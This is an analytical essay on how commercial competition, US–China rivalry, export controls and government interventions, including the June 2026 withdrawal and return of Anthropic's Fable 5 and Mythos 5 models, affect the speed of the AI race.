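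| Date in 2024 | Company | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek | Released V2 at RMB 1 for input and RMB 2 for output |
| 11 May | Zhipu AI | Cut GLM-3-Turbo from RMB 5 to RMB 1 |
| 15 May | ByteDance | Set Doubao's price at RMB 0.8 |
| 21 May | Alibaba | Cut Qwen-Long from RMB 20 to RMB 0.5 |
| 21 May, four hours later | Baidu | Made Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite free |

Liang said that DeepSeek had simply set its price a little above cost and was very surprised by the response. He said that Zhipu had cut the price of only an entry-level product, and that ByteDance was the first to really follow, by cutting the price of its best model to match DeepSeek's. An analyst quoted in The Star's *Alibaba sparks China AI price war with spate of steep discounts* (2024) thought Alibaba was probably responding to ByteDance.

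Liang also believed that the large companies had much higher costs than DeepSeek and were now selling at a loss. If so, they were losing money to keep up with one another. KrASIA is less sure that they lost money overall, because cheap models attract customers who then buy other cloud services. Companies could also choose not to join in. Kai-Fu Lee, the head of the start-up 01.AI, said on 21 May that it would keep charging RMB 20 for its newest model.

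Chinese companies would probably have started an AI price war eventually even without DeepSeek. Fortune (2024) described drastic price cuts as their usual tactic, common in e-commerce and electric vehicles. In March 2024 Alibaba had cut the prices of more than 100 cloud services by as much as 55%, and JD.com had responded the same day. DeepSeek's cheaper design determined when the price war reached language models and how far prices fell.

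But a price war is not necessarily a race for capability. Money spent on discounts cannot buy chips, and Le reported in *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China’s AI market* that the cuts put pressure on start-ups, which have less money to spare. The price war may still have encouraged research into cheaper designs, since a company that copied DeepSeek's efficiency could match its price without losing money. Competitors cut prices again after DeepSeek released V4, and Xiaomi's cut reached 99%, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices*.

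American companies react just as quickly to one another. On 13 May 2026 Altman offered two free months of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to businesses that signed up within 30 days. Less than an hour later, Anthropic raised the weekly limits on its competing tool, Claude Code, by 50%, ProPakistani (2026) reported. Anthropic had enough time to announce the increase in response, but probably not to decide on it from scratch.

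### What governments add

Export controls on chips are the most direct way that rivalry between states changes what companies can build, and they slow some companies down, including DeepSeek. The first controls came seven weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the United States was already trying to hold back Chinese AI before the current race between companies began.

The US government has also tried to speed up its own companies. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded an order that required AI companies to share safety-test results with the government. Loesel (2026) writes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that Trump did so because the requirement threatened to slow innovation and give up the country's lead to China. Days later the White House announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In July 2025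 the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*.

The companies and their investors were to pay for Stargate, and the government helped mostly with publicity, land and permits. In January 2025 President Biden had ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease sites for AI data centres, and that July Trump signed an order to speed up permits. Such help can matter a great deal to a company that has the money to build but cannot get a site or a power connection. It speeds up projects that companies already want to build.

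Government contracts are too small to explain the race. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic took in nearly $200 million a day in the third quarter of 2026.

Companies have still competed for military work. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it would not let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract with language meant to set the same limits, which Altman later called "opportunistic and sloppy", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI renegotiated parts of the contract. Some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT, and Claude overtook it as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. A company that wins the government as a customer can thus lose other customers, though it was unclear whether many programmers stopped using OpenAI's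 products.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its two most advanced models: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

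The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocked the method more than 99% of the time. The government let about 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after a 19-day absence.

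OpenAI had the most to gain from those 19 days, and it was nearly ready to release GPT-5.6. It had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). One outside tester said he had used the model for months. Anthropic's absence therefore did not cause OpenAI to develop GPT-5.6, and there is no sign that it sped up the release.

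The government then held OpenAI back too. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to around 20 approved organisations at the White House's request. Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Officials had tested it by then, and Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

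Google missed the opportunity. It had promised its best new model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June but was still trying to fix its weak programming ability, according to eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026). Late that month Google changed the model's training data, but the results fell short of expectations, according to an account of Bloomberg's reporting carried by WDEZ. Staff were also worried about better models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the same account. Google's problems were partly internal. Half a dozen current and former employees told Axios that poor morale was contributing to the delays (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). Shao (2026) reported that by early September Google had released four smaller Gemini models in 106 days, but still not Gemini 3.5 Pro.

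Meta and SpaceXAI, the owner of the Grok models, released updated models in the week of 9 July, after Fable 5 returned. Nothing in the record shows that any competitor slowed down or sped up because Anthropic's best models were unavailable.

That is only weak evidence that the companies set their pace independently of one another. Everyone could expect Anthropic to return, its older models stayed on sale, and 19 days is too short to plan and train a large model. The government was also restraining OpenAI during some of the same weeks, so we cannot tell what OpenAI would have done otherwise.

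A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was using the order to punish Anthropic after their dispute over military uses. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). If the order was political, it was unrelated to the other companies' plans, which makes their behaviour afterwards easier to interpret. It would also have warned them that they could face similar orders.

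Competition resumed as soon as both models were available. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 7 July, but after GPT-5.6 came out it extended the offer to 19 July. The Decoder thought pressure from OpenAI's lower prices was the likely reason. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic had originally limited the offer because it was unsure of demand and its computing capacity. It may therefore also have found that it had chips to spare.

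The government slowed these releases because of security fears, including fears about foreigners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that officials worried hostile actors could get past Fable 5's safeguards. If governments were indifferent to one another's AI, that worry would be weaker, though criminals would still be a threat, and Fable 5 might have stayed on sale throughout. The delays affected who could use finished models, but there is no sign that they slowed the training of new ones.

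### China as a reason not to slow down

Critics of the restrictions also cited China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limiting American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors win. Companies have used the same argument when they wanted something from the government. In proposals to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI cited Chinese competition to support its requests for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material.

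The argument is much harder to find in companies' internal decisions. Google's code red, OpenAI's alarms over Gemini and Claude, and Meta's war rooms were all responses to competing products. No account of these decisions gives the Chinese government's progress as a reason to hurry, even though Meta was reacting to a Chinese company.

These accounts are a small sample, and reporters may prefer stories about companies fighting each other. Executives can also hold a belief without mentioning it in a memo about product deadlines. In September 2025, Anthropic acted on its concern about China by ending sales to companies under majority Chinese ownership, which an executive expected to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. But that decision limited who could buy from Anthropic and didn't affect how fast it trained models.

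Competition with China can be a sound reason not to pause even when citing it serves a company's interests. Amodei gives authoritarian states as one reason to reject a general pause, yet Anthropic has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. These positions are consistent if the American lead over China is longer than the delay. China is therefore a much better reason to refuse a pause of several years than one of several weeks, and a company that cites it against any delay has to explain why the lead is too short to allow one.

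Better ways to check what laboratories are doing would weaken the argument further, because each country could verify that the other had slowed down instead of relying on trust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

### How companies influence governments

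Companies also influence governments. DeepSeek's R1 was a commercial release by a private company, but it became a measure of how China and the United States were doing. Trump called it "a wake-up call for our industries", although Mok describes the political reaction as subdued compared with the stock market's. Trump also called R1 a positive development because it might allow companies to spend less.

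Anthropic's Mythos models, by contrast, made the government more cautious. The source who told Axios about the request to OpenAI said that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Anthropic had also worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed an executive order on AI security, which Trump signed on 2 June. By August the administration had reportedly completed a framework for testing new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

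Even if governments ignored each other's AI at first, they would probably not continue to, because any defence ministry would take an interest in a model that can break into computer networks, whoever built it and for whatever reason. A race between companies could therefore create a rivalry between states.

### Starting the race, keeping it going and setting its speed

Rivalry between states did little to start the present race between companies. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, and Google later acted to keep its users. The American government saw AI as a contest between states before ChatGPT, but its main step was to restrict China's access to chips, which gave neither company a reason to release a chatbot.

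Rivalry between states matters more to whether the race can stop. If governments were indifferent to each other, the United States could impose a long pause on its own companies without fearing a military disadvantage. Chinese companies might still take those companies' customers, so American companies would lobby against the pause. Rivalry with China adds a military objection, which even a government willing to bear the commercial losses would take seriously.

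The companies' speed from month to month depends mostly on their closest competitors, their customers and how many chips they can get. Governments have sped companies up by helping them build and slowed them down by delaying their releases. Removing the rivalry between states could even make the race faster, because without export controls DeepSeek could buy Nvidia's best chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have a closer competitor than they have now.
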